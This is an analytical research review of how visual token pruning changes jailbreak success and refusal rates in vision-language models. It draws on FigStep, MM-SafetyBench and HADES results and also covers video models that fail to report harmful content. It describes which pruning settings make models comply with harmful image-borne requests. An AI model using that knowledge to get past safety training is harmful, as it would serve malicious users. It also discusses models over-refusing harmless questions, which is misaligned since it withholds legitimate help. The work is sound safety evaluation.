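The drop at 80% is small enough to be mostly noise, since each measured rate has a standard error of about 2 points if the sample was about 500 questions. The drops at 95% and 99% are far too large for that, and they come at the pruning rates where whole words start to disappear. The calculation of when words disappear is crude, because a word can become unreadable long before its last token is gone, and because patches exchange information inside the vision encoder, so the remaining tokens may hold traces of a deleted word.

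Wang and colleagues explain the flat part of the curve with a short argument. If random pruning keeps a share $k$ of all tokens, it keeps on average a share $k$ of the harmful ones and the same share of the harmless ones. With $S$ for the total attention weight (before normalization) on harmful tokens and $N$ for the total on harmless ones, the harmful share after pruning is roughly

$$\frac{kS}{kS + kN} = \frac{S}{S + N}$$

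which is what it was before. But $k$ cancels out at any pruning rate, so the argument would predict a flat curve all the way to 99%. It describes an average, and with six tokens left the average hardly matters, because most individual images will have lost the harmful part altogether or kept only a fragment. Wang and colleagues put the fall at extreme rates down to severe loss of information, which seems right.

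The formula $u \times c$ gives a rough estimate of how much the model missed. If its willingness to comply stayed the same, the fall from 59.4% to 34.9% means the model no longer registered about 41% of the requests at the 99% pruning rate. The real share was probably higher, because six random patches can seldom convey a typed phrase, and because an answer in this benchmark's advice scenarios can count as unsafe merely for lacking a disclaimer. Such answers may make up a good part of the remaining 34.9%.

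The same goes for the ranking methods above 95% pruning, where attack success and usefulness both collapsed. When both fall, the lower attack success rate suggests that the model is disabled. A model whose usefulness scores stay stable can still have lost some of its ability to read text in images, because general benchmarks can miss that loss. With Gu and colleagues' method at 75% pruning, Qwen2.5-VL scored 2,302 on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, against 2,295 without pruning, but its reading score on OCRBench fell from 861 to 753.

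### What the score of 0 can and can't separate

Gu and colleagues prompt the judge, GPT-5 mini, to decide first whether the model understood the harmful intent. Their example of a misunderstanding is a model that tells a user who asks how to build a bomb that an apple is a fruit. The judge sees the original malicious request and the model's answer, but not the image, so it has to infer from the answer alone what the model understood. This is easy in the apple example but harder for an answer like the product-development plan, which could get a 0 for missing the harmful intent or a 3 for engaging with the request without any warning.

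The harmless output rate is a share of all answers, including those that score 0, so missing the harmful content lowers the rate, just as complying does. A rise in the rate is therefore fairly trustworthy, since a model can't raise it by missing the harm unless the judge mistakes an irrelevant answer for a refusal. There is also separate evidence that refusals can increase with little loss of reading ability. When Gu and colleagues' method removed only 25% of the tokens, Qwen2.5-VL's OCRBench score fell slightly, from 861 to 855, while its refuse-to-answer rate on the FigStep images rose from 19% to 25.5%.

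A fall in the harmless output rate is much harder to interpret. VTW lowered Qwen2.5-VL's rate on HADES by 15 points, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 84.4% to 65.4% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture. The model may have complied with some of the requests it had refused before pruning, and it may have given confused answers to others because it could no longer process the images properly. Gu and colleagues could settle this with the judgments they already have, but they don't report how many answers scored 0.

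The human audit doesn't settle this either. With only 100 samples, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 81% to 94% for keyword matching (89% agreement) and from about 90% to 98% for the judge (96% agreement). The judge is probably better, but it's uncertain by how much. More importantly, the harmless output rate depends only on whether an answer scored 1. If the human labels also recorded only whether the model had refused, the judge could mislabel every misunderstanding as compliance and still agree with them perfectly. To audit the score-0 rule, people would need to label misunderstandings as such, preferably on a sample with many of them.

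### Harmful content that a model should report

When a model screens videos for a platform or summarizes them for a viewer, missing harmful content is itself a safety failure. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) tested five open video models on clips containing violence, crime or pornography that a human viewer would easily notice. They report a harmful omission rate, meant to measure how often the models fail to mention visible harmful content. Averaged over the models, this rate was between 76% and 100% for every type of content and test condition.

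The paper is framed around summaries, but in the main experiments Cao and colleagues asked the models a direct question, such as whether the video contained violence, and counted a "no" as an omission. A model that misses violence when asked about it would presumably also leave it out of an unprompted summary, so the omission rate for summaries could be even higher. A "yes" wasn't always good evidence that the model had detected the harmful content. When asked for details, the models often described a harmless part of the video or something that wasn't there. In all nine examples the paper shows, the model got the time of the harmful content wrong, sometimes giving a time past the end of the video.

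Three proposed causes could explain why video models miss harmful content. The models sample only a few frames, often 8 to 32, and can skip the harmful ones entirely. They then reduce the number of tokens for each frame, which blurs small details. Finally, the language model may make little use of the visual information it does receive and rely instead on what the text makes likely.

Skipped frames can't be the whole explanation, because the models also missed harmful content that was present in every frame. To test the third cause, Cao and colleagues compared one model, LLaVA-Video-7B, with its vision encoder. Using the encoder's features alone, they could identify many more of the harmful videos than the full model did. They conclude that the language model suppresses visual evidence. But LLaVA-Video also averages neighboring image tokens before passing them to the language model, so that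 step could cause some of the gap.

This averaging, or downsampling, blends tokens together, while the pruning methods discussed so far keep some and discard the rest. Cao and colleagues give the example of reducing a 14 by 14 grid of tokens to 7 by 7. Each of the 49 new tokens blends four old ones, regardless of their position or content, so a harmful detail that filled one token now makes up a quarter of a blend. Pruning 75% of the tokens would also leave 49, but the harmful detail would either survive intact or disappear, depending on how highly its token ranked. The omission rates are therefore weak evidence of what FastV or FasterVLM would do to the same videos.

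*Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, comes closer to isolating the effect of compression. They took videos that had harmful content in every sampled frame but that five models had already failed to flag. They applied two defenses that clean up the frames and ran the models with and without token compression. Detection rose from 4.8% to 11.0% when they switched compression off. VideoLLaMA3's detection rate rose 28 points on pornography but fell 4 on violence, while two other models hardly changed.

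Zhu and colleagues take this as confirmation that compression discards the harmful evidence. It does seem to discard some, but the models still missed 89% of these videos without compression, so most of the failures need another explanation. The effect of compression could also be larger than measured, since models trained on compressed tokens may not handle uncompressed ones well. The detection rate also counts refusals as detections, assuming the harmful content triggered them, so a model that refused to discuss any video would get a perfect score.

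Models miss harmful content in ordinary videos too. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), models given the video or frames from it flagged 24% to 58% of the TikTok videos that human annotators had judged harmful. The audit didn't vary token compression, so it can't show how many of the misses came from lost tokens.

### What a benchmark has to record

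To tell whether a model refused harmful content or failed to see it, a benchmark has to measure understanding separately from behavior. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) recommends checking whether a model understood the input before scoring its safety. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the answers of six video models into harmful, refusal and safe, and used a separate neutral prompt to test what the models saw. On a subset of 300 videos, about 90% of the responses to the neutral prompt at least partly matched the video's harmful intent. Yet when harmful videos came with harmless-sounding questions, the models gave harmful answers 48% of the time and refused only 14% of the time. Since the models usually recognized the harmful content, a failure to see it can't explain most of those harmful answers.

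However, text-guided pruning can keep different tokens when the comprehension check uses a separate prompt, so the model might read harmful text during the check that it missed during the actual test. The benchmark would need to reuse the tokens kept for the original question. It would also need to record when the model refuses to describe the image, since a refusal that doesn't name the harm leaves the model's understanding unknown.

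Harmless controls can help with both problems. The benchmarks in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, which include MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K, contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025) warns about this and scores task completion separately from harm. For a FigStep image, a good control would be a harmless request, such as steps to bake bread, in the same layout and type size. It would show whether the model can still read this kind of image after pruning and whether it refuses these images regardless of content.

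| Answer to the harmful request | Answer to the harmless control | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses | Follows the instruction | The model recognized the harm |
| Refuses | Refuses | The model refuses this kind of image in general |
| Complies | Follows the instruction | The model read the request and didn't refuse |
| Irrelevant or generic | Irrelevant or generic | The model can't read the image |
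| Irrelevant or generic | Follows the instruction | Unclear: pruning may have removed only the harmful words, or the model may be evading the request |

The comprehension check is most useful in the last case. Also running every pair without pruning would show which failures pruning caused. For content that a model should report, the equivalent controls are harmless videos, which catch false alarms. A "yes" should count only if the model can describe what the video shows. With commercial models, the benchmark should also log inputs that the provider's filter blocks, as the TikTok audit did, because a blocked input provides no evidence of what the model understood.

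Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report how often their pruned models refuse harmless requests. The stable MME score suggests that Qwen2.5-VL didn't start refusing ordinary questions about pictures, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse a recipe laid out like a FigStep attack.

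## Experiments on which tokens are removed

Random pruning barely changed how often LLaVA-1.5 complied with harmful requests, while the ranking methods made it comply more often, so the choice of tokens must matter. Wang and colleagues think that removing harmless background shifts the model's attention to the harmful parts of the image. Gu and colleagues' pruning method made models refuse more often. They think that image tokens that fit poorly with the text disturb the language model's safety training.

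### Attention shifting onto harmful tokens

For each token that a text token attends to, the model computes a match score $z$, turns it into a weight, $e^z$, and divides that by the sum of all the weights. The resulting shares add up to 1, so if some tokens are removed, their share is split among the rest.

Wang and colleagues split the image tokens into a harmful set $M$ and a harmless background $B$, and add up the weights (before division) in each:

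$$S = \sum_{j \in M} e^{z_j}, \qquad N = \sum_{j \in B} e^{z_j}, \qquad \rho = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of image attention that goes to harmful content. Ranking methods mostly discard background tokens, which shrinks $N$ and leaves $S$ about the same, so $\rho$ rises. It would reach 1 if no background were left.

Suppose 36 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens are harmful and have a weight of 4 each, while the other 540 are background and have a weight of 1 each. Then $S$ is 144, $N$ is 540, and the harmful share is 144/684, or 0.21. A method that keeps all 36 harmful tokens and 108 background tokens raises the share to 144/252, or 0.57. Random pruning to the same number of tokens keeps about 9 harmful and 135 background tokens, which leaves the share at 0.21.

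The example probably exaggerates the effect. It gives every background token the same weight, so the discarded tokens held 63% of the image's attention, whereas real methods are designed to discard the tokens that matter least. If attention in the language model is as uneven as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found it to be in the vision encoder, the bottom 75% of tokens hold at most about a fifth of it, and removing them would raise the harmful share only from 0.21 to about 0.26.

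### What changes when the text counts too

Wang and colleagues leave text tokens out of the formula, arguing that these would add terms to the denominator but not change the conclusion. That is true for selective pruning, but including text tokens does change the conclusion for random pruning. The last column below adds text tokens with a total weight of 700.

| Image tokens kept | $S$ | $N$ | Harmful share of attention to the image | Harmful share of all attention |
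| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 576 | 144 | 540 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 36 harmful, 108 background | 144 | 108 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 9 harmful, 135 background (random) | 36 | 135 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Selective pruning still raises the harmful share, but by much less. Even with no background left, the share would be only 144/844, or 0.17. Random pruning now lowers it, because the image loses tokens and the text doesn't. If random pruning keeps a share $k$ of the image tokens and the text has total weight $T$, the harmful share becomes

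$$\frac{kS}{kS + kN + T} = \frac{S}{S + N + T/k}$$

which falls as $k$ gets smaller. So Wang and colleagues' claim that random pruning leaves the harmful share unchanged holds only for attention within the image.

*CAR* (Jiang, Dong et al., 2026) measured this loss of attention to the image in Qwen2.5-VL. After about 90% of the image tokens were pruned, the share of the text's attention that went to the image in the middle layers fell to between 51% and 64% of its original value. This happened with every selection method tested, including random sampling.

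On MM-SafetyBench, randomly pruning up to 70% of image tokens hardly changed LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate. If compliance depended on the harmful share of all attention, that rate should have fallen well before whole words started to disappear, because random pruning lowers the share. In the example, keeping half the image tokens at random lowers it from 0.10 to 0.07. Either the harmful share of attention within the image matters more than the harmful share of all attention, or the harmful share of attention doesn't drive compliance.

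A technique from Jiang and colleagues could help separate these possibilities. They increase the match score of every kept image token by a constant, the logarithm of the original number of image tokens divided by the number kept. At a 75% pruning rate, this multiplies each kept token's weight by four. After random pruning in the example, it would bring the harmful share of all attention back to 0.10 and leave the share within the image at 0.21. If attack success stayed the same with and without the constant, the harmful share of all attention would probably not matter much. Jiang and colleagues used the technique to recover accuracy, mainly at locating objects in pictures, and didn't measure refusals.

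### Removing the foreground or the background

Wang and colleagues also removed the foreground or the background of MM-SafetyBench images and measured the effect on LLaVA-1.5.

| Removed | Attack success rate | ScienceQA score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 59.4% | 69.6 |
| Foreground | 50.0% | 65.3 |
| Background | 65.9% | 69.5 |

The foreground result suggests, unsurprisingly, that much of the harmful content is in the foreground. It is weak evidence about attention, though, because the model may have missed the request. Random pruning lowered attack success this far only when it removed more than 90% of the tokens.

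The figures for the background result (65.87% and 69.46) are identical, to two decimal places, to those for ordinary pruning with TRIM. This suggests that "background removed" is the TRIM run under another name. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they told foreground from background. If they are the same run, the background result only repeats the finding that TRIM makes the model less safe and doesn't help explain why.

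Low-ranked tokens also may not be background. *See What You Are Told* (2025) shows that some image tokens attract strong attention even though they are unrelated to the text. These tokens have unusually large activations in the same few dimensions as the start-of-sequence token, which language models also attend to heavily regardless of content. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (2025) finds that attention scores favor certain positions and can also favor the padding around an image. A pruning method that relies on attention might therefore keep blank padding and discard part of an object.

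Researchers could run a cleaner test on FigStep images by deleting the blank white patches and keeping every letter, without using attention scores to choose what to remove. If compliance rose, that would mean the white background had been protecting the model.

### The temperature test

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments changed the model's attention directly. They took LLaVA-1.5 with TRIM and divided the match scores of the image tokens by a number $\tau$, called the temperature, before the model normalized them. A higher temperature flattens attention. At $\tau = 1.9$, for example, weights of 4 and 1 become about 2.1 and 1. To measure how concentrated attention was, they used attention entropy:

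$$H = -\sum_{i} \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is token $i$'s share of the attention that goes to the kept image tokens. Attention spread evenly over 10 tokens has an entropy of 2.3, and attention spread evenly over 16 has an entropy of 2.8.

As they lowered the temperature from 1.9 to the normal value of 1.0, entropy fell from 2.8 to 2.3 and attack success on MM-SafetyBench rose from 58% to 65%. This is the best evidence for their account, because adjusting the temperature changes how strongly the model attends to the tokens without deleting any.

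However, the model's ScienceQA accuracy also varied, between 60% and 69%, which Wang and colleagues describe as relatively stable. Unmodified TRIM, which corresponds to a temperature of 1.0, scores 69.5%, so the low scores must come from the flattened settings. The changes that made the model safer therefore also lowered its accuracy by up to nine points, about twice the loss from removing the foreground. In relative terms, attack success fell by 11% and accuracy by up to 13%, so the model may have complied less often simply because it worked less well.

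Applying the temperature only to the image tokens, and not the text, changed both how much total attention the image received and how evenly the image tokens shared it, which makes the result harder to interpret. The test also covered only temperatures that made attention flatter than normal. The case for the attention account would be much stronger if temperatures below 1.0 raised attack success further while accuracy held steady.

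### Entropy across pruning methods

Wang and colleagues also compare entropy with the attack success rate, averaged over their three safety benchmarks. The third column, added for this report, gives the number of tokens that would produce the same entropy if attention were spread evenly across them.

| Method | Attention entropy | Equivalent number of tokens | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
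| Full-token inference | 3.39 | 30 | 54.0% |
| Random pruning | 3.20 | 25 | 52.7% |
| HiPrune | 2.79 | 16 | 59.8% |
| FasterVLM | 2.74 | 15 | 63.2% |
| SparseVLM | 2.64 | 14 | 62.7% |
| PruMerge | 2.51 | 12 | 61.9% |
| TRIM | 2.31 | 10 | 62.3% |
| FitPrune | 2.21 | 9 | 63.1% |

The paper reports a strong negative correlation between entropy and attack success rate, and over all eight rows it is about −0.88. But nearly all of it comes from the gap between the first two rows and the six ranking methods. Among the ranking methods alone, the correlation is about −0.45, and without HiPrune it is close to zero. FasterVLM has the second-highest entropy of the six and the highest attack success rate. The table shows that ranking methods have lower entropy and make LLaVA-1.5 comply more often, but anything else these methods have in common could explain the higher compliance just as well.

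In the temperature test, flattening TRIM's attention to an entropy of 2.8 lowered its attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench to 58%. HiPrune has almost the same entropy without any intervention, but its rate on that benchmark in this table is 69.4%. So entropy can't be the main factor in how often a pruned model complies.

Entropy can also fall a lot when little attention has moved. If the discarded tokens held only a fifth of the image's attention, spread thinly over hundreds of patches, removing them could lower the entropy from 3.39 to about 2.3, but each remaining token's attention would increase by only a quarter.

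Random pruning lowered entropy by only 0.19, which suggests that the simple formula leaves something out. If attention weights stayed fixed and the surviving tokens shared attention about as unevenly as before, keeping a quarter of the tokens would lower entropy by roughly $\log 4$, or 1.39. Random pruning may often delete the few tokens that dominate attention, which would make attention more even across the rest. Or the model may compute quite different weights once the tokens are gone, in which case $S$ may not stay constant under selective pruning either.

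### Why attention might lead to compliance

The formula describes where attention goes but not how the model responds. A model has to attend to a harmful phrase to recognize it as harmful, so extra attention could just as well produce more refusals. A complete account would also have to explain why the extra attention leads to compliance instead.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, offer a possible reason. They trained simple classifiers to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using the internal activations of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, another open model. On text-only requests, the classifiers were about 90% accurate in the middle layers, but on requests with images they were only about 65% accurate. Classifiers trained on text-only requests labeled about 70% of the unsafe requests with images as safe.

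If LLaVA-1.5 often fails to represent a harmful image as harmful, increasing its attention to the image might help it carry out the request without making a refusal more likely. In a model that recognizes harmful images more reliably, the same increase might lead to more refusals. This difference could explain some of the disagreement between the two pruning studies, though neither tested that explanation.

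### Image tokens that fit poorly with the text

Gu and colleagues start from the same weakness, which is that the language model learned from text to refuse harmful requests, and image tokens don't fully match that input. They suspect that the worst-matching tokens act as noise and make the model's responses unpredictable. If so, removing them should let the original safety training work better.

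Research on whole models gives this idea some support. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) measured how far each model's image tokens are from its text tokens. Across five open models, the size of this gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the rate of unsafe answers on HADES, though with so few models this could easily be a coincidence. They got stronger evidence by training models with a penalty on the gap, which reduced the unsafe rate by up to 16.3%.

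However, their results don't show that a few badly matched tokens cause the trouble. In the version of LLaVA they examined, image tokens were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from each other. If nearly all the image tokens are that far from the text, removing the most distant ones may not help much.

To rank individual tokens, Gu and colleagues define the distance of image token $j$ from the text as

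$$D_j = \min_{i \in R} \left(-a_{i,j}\right) = -\max_{i \in R} a_{i,j}$$

where $R$ is the last half of the text tokens and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from text token $i$ to image token $j$, averaged over the attention heads. The researchers use only the last half because later text tokens have had more opportunity to take in information from the image and the earlier words. A token counts as distant if none of these text tokens attends to it strongly.

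They then compared three ways of choosing which tokens to remove. Removing the most distant tokens increased refusals, removing the least distant ones sharply reduced them, and random removal fell in between. The three methods ranked in the same order on tests of hallucination, where a model describes things that aren't in the image. The choice of tokens clearly matters, but this experiment can't show that poor alignment is the reason. Removing the least distant tokens deletes the parts of the image that the text relies on most, so the model may have missed the harmful requests.

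That would also reconcile this result with Wang and colleagues' foreground test, where the model looked safer, because missing a harmful request lowers both attack success and refusals.

Gu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL on FigStep, leaving out requests that already worked as plain text. The average distance was smaller for attacks the model resisted than for those that succeeded, which means the model tended to refuse when the text attended more strongly to the image. They interpret this as a sign of good alignment, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a model has to attend to a harmful request to recognize it.

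The tokens the method removed also had lower cosine similarity (a comparison of two vectors' directions) to the average text token than the tokens it kept. Low attention and low similarity are therefore correlated, but this result doesn't show which causes the other. Attention could create the similarity, because text tokens absorb information from the tokens they attend to. Ranking tokens by cosine similarity alone and removing the least similar ones would test whether refusals still increase. *SafePTR* (2025), a defense that also removes tokens, uses their distance from the model's internal representation of a safety instruction, which is closer to cosine similarity than to attention.

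### Removing low-attention tokens in both studies

Since $D_j$ is the negative of attention, removing the most distant tokens removes those that receive the least attention from the text. Text-guided pruning does much the same, but the common score described earlier averages attention over a set of text tokens, while Gu and colleagues take the maximum. The average was the second-best of the three options they tried.

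On HADES, Qwen2.5-VL had a refuse-to-answer rate of 30.0% and a harmless output rate of 72.3% with their method. Both are within half a percentage point of the rates with FastV, which also ranks tokens by the attention they receive. The misalignment account doesn't seem to identify a different kind of token than FastV does here.

Yet the two studies report opposite effects from removing low-attention tokens. In Wang and colleagues' study, attacks succeeded more often under all six ranking methods. Gu and colleagues' method raised the average rate of harmless outputs from 40.0% to 50.1% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 26.1% to 32.8% on LLaVA-OneVision. The different models could explain this, as could several other differences between the studies.

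| | Wang and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the ranking | Vision encoder or text, depending on the method | Last half of the text, inside the language model |
| Settings | Existing methods at a 75% pruning rate | Layer and pruning rate chosen for each benchmark |
| Tokens removed | Described as mostly background | In a published jailbreak example, many over the harmful lettering |
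| Outcome measured | Compliance | Refusal |

The source of the attention ranking matters because different sources can rank different tokens low. FasterVLM removes patches that receive little attention from the vision encoder's summary token, even if the user's question is about them. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that redundant tokens aren't necessarily badly aligned. That is a reasonable defense of their account against the results for vision-centric methods, but it works less well for FitPrune and SparseVLM, which are text-guided and raised attack success just as much.

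The settings matter because Gu and colleagues chose theirs to improve safety, whereas Wang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve accuracy. For each benchmark, Gu and colleagues tried every layer with pruning rates of 25%, 50% and 75% on a validation set, then used the best combination on the remaining examples. It is therefore unsurprising that they found safer settings. Depth probably explains part of the gain, since refusals on the FigStep images became far more frequent when they moved FastV's pruning to the middle layers. Takezoe et al. (2026) also find in *LearnPruner* that attention is a good guide to pruning in those layers.

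The image content covered by the removed tokens may matter most. In Gu and colleagues' jailbreak example, their method removes more of the harmful lettering than FastV does at the same layer and pruning rate. By that point, the text tokens may have already taken in information from the lettering and stopped attending to it. The method would then shrink $S$ instead of $N$ in the earlier formula, so the harmful share would fall. This result is therefore compatible with Wang and colleagues' account, although Gu and colleagues use it to support a different one. But it's only one example, and Gu and colleagues don't report how often the removed tokens cover harmful content across a whole benchmark.

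As with the MM-SafetyBench results, the outcome measures do not rule out that compliance and refusals would both rise on one model. A direct test would be to run TRIM, FastV and Gu et al.'s method on the same model, with the harmful patches labeled in advance to show which method removed them.

### Adding a blank image

A blank image is another way to examine both accounts, because it contains no harmful content and is unrelated to the request. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 harmful text requests, with and without the same blank white image. The image was the only difference, and they pruned no tokens.

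With a blank image, attack success fell by 5 to 18 points on three commercial models. But it rose by 33 points on Pixtral-12B, an open model, and by 39 on a second open model, which appears to be LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model Wang and colleagues used. Zou and colleagues also found that blank images pushed LLaVA-1.5's activations toward those of safe requests. So harmless image tokens don't generally protect this model, as they might be expected to if they dilute attention to harmful content. Wang and colleagues could still argue that background helps when the harmful content is also in the image, which is the case their formula describes.

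The blank-image result also fits poorly with Gu and colleagues' explanation. A white square has no connection to the text, so it should be a good source of badly matched tokens. But on Qwen2.5-VL, attack success rose only from 4% to 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Blank patches may carry too little information to disturb the model, or the model may refuse plain harmful text too firmly for a small disturbance to show.

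Results for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B suggest that the number of blank tokens can matter. Zhang, Feng and colleagues gave it harmless questions that sounded sensitive. It refused 54% of them without an image, 73% with a blank image of 64 tokens, and 86% with one of 2,304 tokens. Adding a similar amount of irrelevant text didn't increase refusals, so input length wasn't the cause. Pruning blank background might therefore make this model refuse less often, even when the image contains nothing harmful for attention to shift onto. Researchers could test this by pruning the large blank image to 64 tokens and asking the same questions.

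## Experiments on where in the model tokens are removed

Text tokens absorb information from the image layer by layer, so pruning too early might remove a harmful phrase before it can trigger a refusal. The same pruning a few layers later might leave the refusal intact. Experiments on Qwen2.5-VL show that pruning depth has a large effect on refusal, although the best depth varies between benchmarks and models.

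### How image information reaches the text

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) traced the flow of information through LLaVA models in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They asked the models ordinary questions about photographs, stopped one group of tokens from attending to another for about nine layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers, the probability fell by about 60% on average when they stopped the question's tokens from attending to the image around the first few layers. When they did this around layer 10, it fell by about 21% on four of the six types of question.

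The early transfer came mostly from patches that didn't show the objects mentioned in the question, and the later transfer came mostly from patches that did. The model seems to pass on a general impression of the picture first and the relevant details afterwards. The position where the model begins its answer received little information directly from the image and relied instead on the question's tokens, which by then carried the visual information.

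*Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced VTW, tested how complete this transfer is. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 1,866 on MME with all its image tokens, 971 with no image, and 1,872 with every image token removed for the last 16 of its 32 layers. Essentially all the image information required for MME had therefore passed into the text tokens by halfway through the model. *HiDrop* (2026) reports the same pattern on this model. Removing all the image tokens in shallow or middle layers ruined performance, but the deep layers worked without them.

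A jailbreak typed into an image may require more visual detail than an MME question. *When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) finds that most image tokens become redundant with the text in deeper layers, but a few still carry unique information. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the usefulness of image tokens depends strongly on the task. Neither paper shows how deep in the model the text tokens come to hold all the information in a harmful phrase.

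### Pruning at every layer of Qwen2.5-VL

Gu and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-VL's 28 layers for the best settings. The highest refuse-to-answer rate on the SafeBench validation questions was 37%, at layer 13, which was 17 points above full-token inference. They call the layers where pruning clearly helps "robust-pruning layers".

The gain shrank to 12.5 points on the remaining questions, where refusals rose from 19.0% to 31.5%. Some shrinkage is expected, because the best of 84 combinations of layer and pruning rate on a small sample usually looks better than it is. The test percentages for Qwen2.5-VL are all multiples of 1/400, so the validation set probably had about 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 5 points.

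The table shows the useful range of layers for each benchmark and the settings that they selected.

| Benchmark | Useful layers, Qwen2.5-VL | Selected setting, Qwen2.5-VL | Selected setting, LLaVA-OneVision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeBench | 13 to 17 | Layer 13, 75% pruned | Layer 4, 75% pruned |
| HADES | 1 to 12 | Layer 2, 75% pruned | Layer 5, 75% pruned |
| MM-SafetyBench | 9 to 12 | Layer 11, 50% pruned | Layer 3, 75% pruned |

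No layer of Qwen2.5-VL is in the useful range for all three benchmarks. On LLaVA-OneVision, the best layers for pruning are all early, including the one for SafeBench, where Qwen2.5-VL did best with pruning in the middle layers. Other layers can also help. For example, pruning at layer 14 increased SafeBench refusals on both models.

The LLaVA-OneVision gains may be slightly inflated, because the scores probably include the questions that the researchers used to choose the layers. The reported percentages are multiples of 1/500 on SafeBench and 1/750 on HADES, and the complete benchmarks have 500 and 750 questions.

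"Layer 13" may also be shorthand for pruning in several steps. Removing 75% of the tokens at layer 13 would leave Qwen2.5-VL with 9,648 image tokens to process, summed over its layers. The reported total is 10,512, which exactly matches removing a quarter of the original tokens at each of layers 13, 15 and 17, or 75% at layer 15 alone. Either way, the SafeBench result is better evidence for pruning somewhere in the middle of the model than for pruning at layer 13 in particular.

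Gu and colleagues explain the useful range of layers by arguing that the text has absorbed the well-aligned visual information by the middle layers. On the FigStep images, the average distance between the image tokens and the text is smallest there. Their counterfeit-certificates example fits this explanation, since the model named the certificates in its refusal even though pruning had removed much of the lettering.

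But a small distance means the text attends strongly to the image in those layers. Pruning there may therefore interrupt the transfer of image information to the text, leaving the model with enough to recognize the topic but not enough to carry out the instruction. The explanation also doesn't account for HADES, where the best layer was the second.

### FastV at two depths

On HADES, Qwen2.5-VL refused 30.0% of the time when Gu and colleagues' method pruned visual tokens at layer 2, and 29.8% of the time with FastV. On SafeBench, where their method pruned from layer 13, the refusal rate was 31.5%, compared with 0% for FastV. If FastV pruned at layer 2 on both benchmarks, the two methods gave similar results at the same depth and very different results at different depths, which would suggest that depth matters more than how the methods score tokens.

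FastV very likely pruned after layer 2 in this comparison, although the paper doesn't state the layer and says only that the researchers kept the original implementations of the methods they compared. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), who introduced FastV in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, made the layer adjustable, but their best-known setting prunes after layer 2. FastV's total of 12,384 tokens on Qwen2.5-VL also fits this setting, since it is exactly what remains after removing 25% of the image tokens after layer 2. Removing 50% after layer 15 would give the same total, but layer 15 is in the range to which Gu and colleagues later moved FastV as a change from its original setting.

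Gu and colleagues tested the effect of depth more directly by moving FastV to layers 13 to 17, which raised the refusal rate on SafeBench from zero to 29.5%. Their own method, which uses a different scoring rule, reached 32.5% in the same comparison. Most of the increase therefore came from changing the depth. The scoring rule added three points, which could be chance with about 400 questions.

The pruning rate may have changed along with the depth, but that probably explains little of the increase in refusals. At a 25% pruning rate in the middle layers, FastV performed similarly to Gu and colleagues' method, which had a refusal rate of 25.5%. FastV probably used the same rate at layer 2, where it had no refusals. The scoring rule did matter at a 75% pruning rate, where FastV was clearly worse. FastV scores image tokens only by the attention they receive from the last text token, which may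 be too little information for choosing the few tokens to keep.

Pruning later isn't always safer. Early pruning with FastV more than tripled Qwen2.5-VL's refusals on HADES, and LLaVA-OneVision did best on SafeBench with pruning at layer 4. VTW removes no tokens until its chosen layer, yet it cut Qwen2.5-VL's SafeBench refusals from 19% to about 5%.

Gu and colleagues don't report the layer at which VTW removes image tokens either. They tried to match total compression across methods, and matching the totals for FastV or their own method would put VTW's cut at around layers 18 to 22. If so, Qwen2.5-VL still needed its image tokens much later than LLaVA-1.5 did on MME. That could explain the drop in Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE, but so could a cut that came too early.

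A cleaner experiment would run FastV's score, Gu and colleagues' score and random selection at every layer, with the same pruning rate and questions. It would also check whether the model could still read each request. If random pruning at layer 13 produced nearly as many refusals as the two scores, the choice of tokens would matter little at that depth.

Researchers could use the same approach to test Wang and colleagues' results on LLaVA-1.5. FasterVLM discards tokens before the language model starts, but researchers could keep its ranking and delay the removal until layer 13. If attacks then succeeded only as often as they do with all tokens kept, early removal would be part of the reason FasterVLM makes the model comply more often.

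### Where refusal forms

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao et al., 2025) looked for signs of refusal before the model writes anything. At each layer, it converted the model's internal state at the end of the prompt into scores for every word in the vocabulary, then measured how well those scores matched a list of words typical of refusals, such as "sorry". In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, which has 32 layers, harmful prompts differed most from harmless ones between layers 16 and 29, a range chosen using only six prompts of each kind. The signal was weaker and peaked later for disguised harmful requests than for direct ones, and adding a generated image delayed it further.

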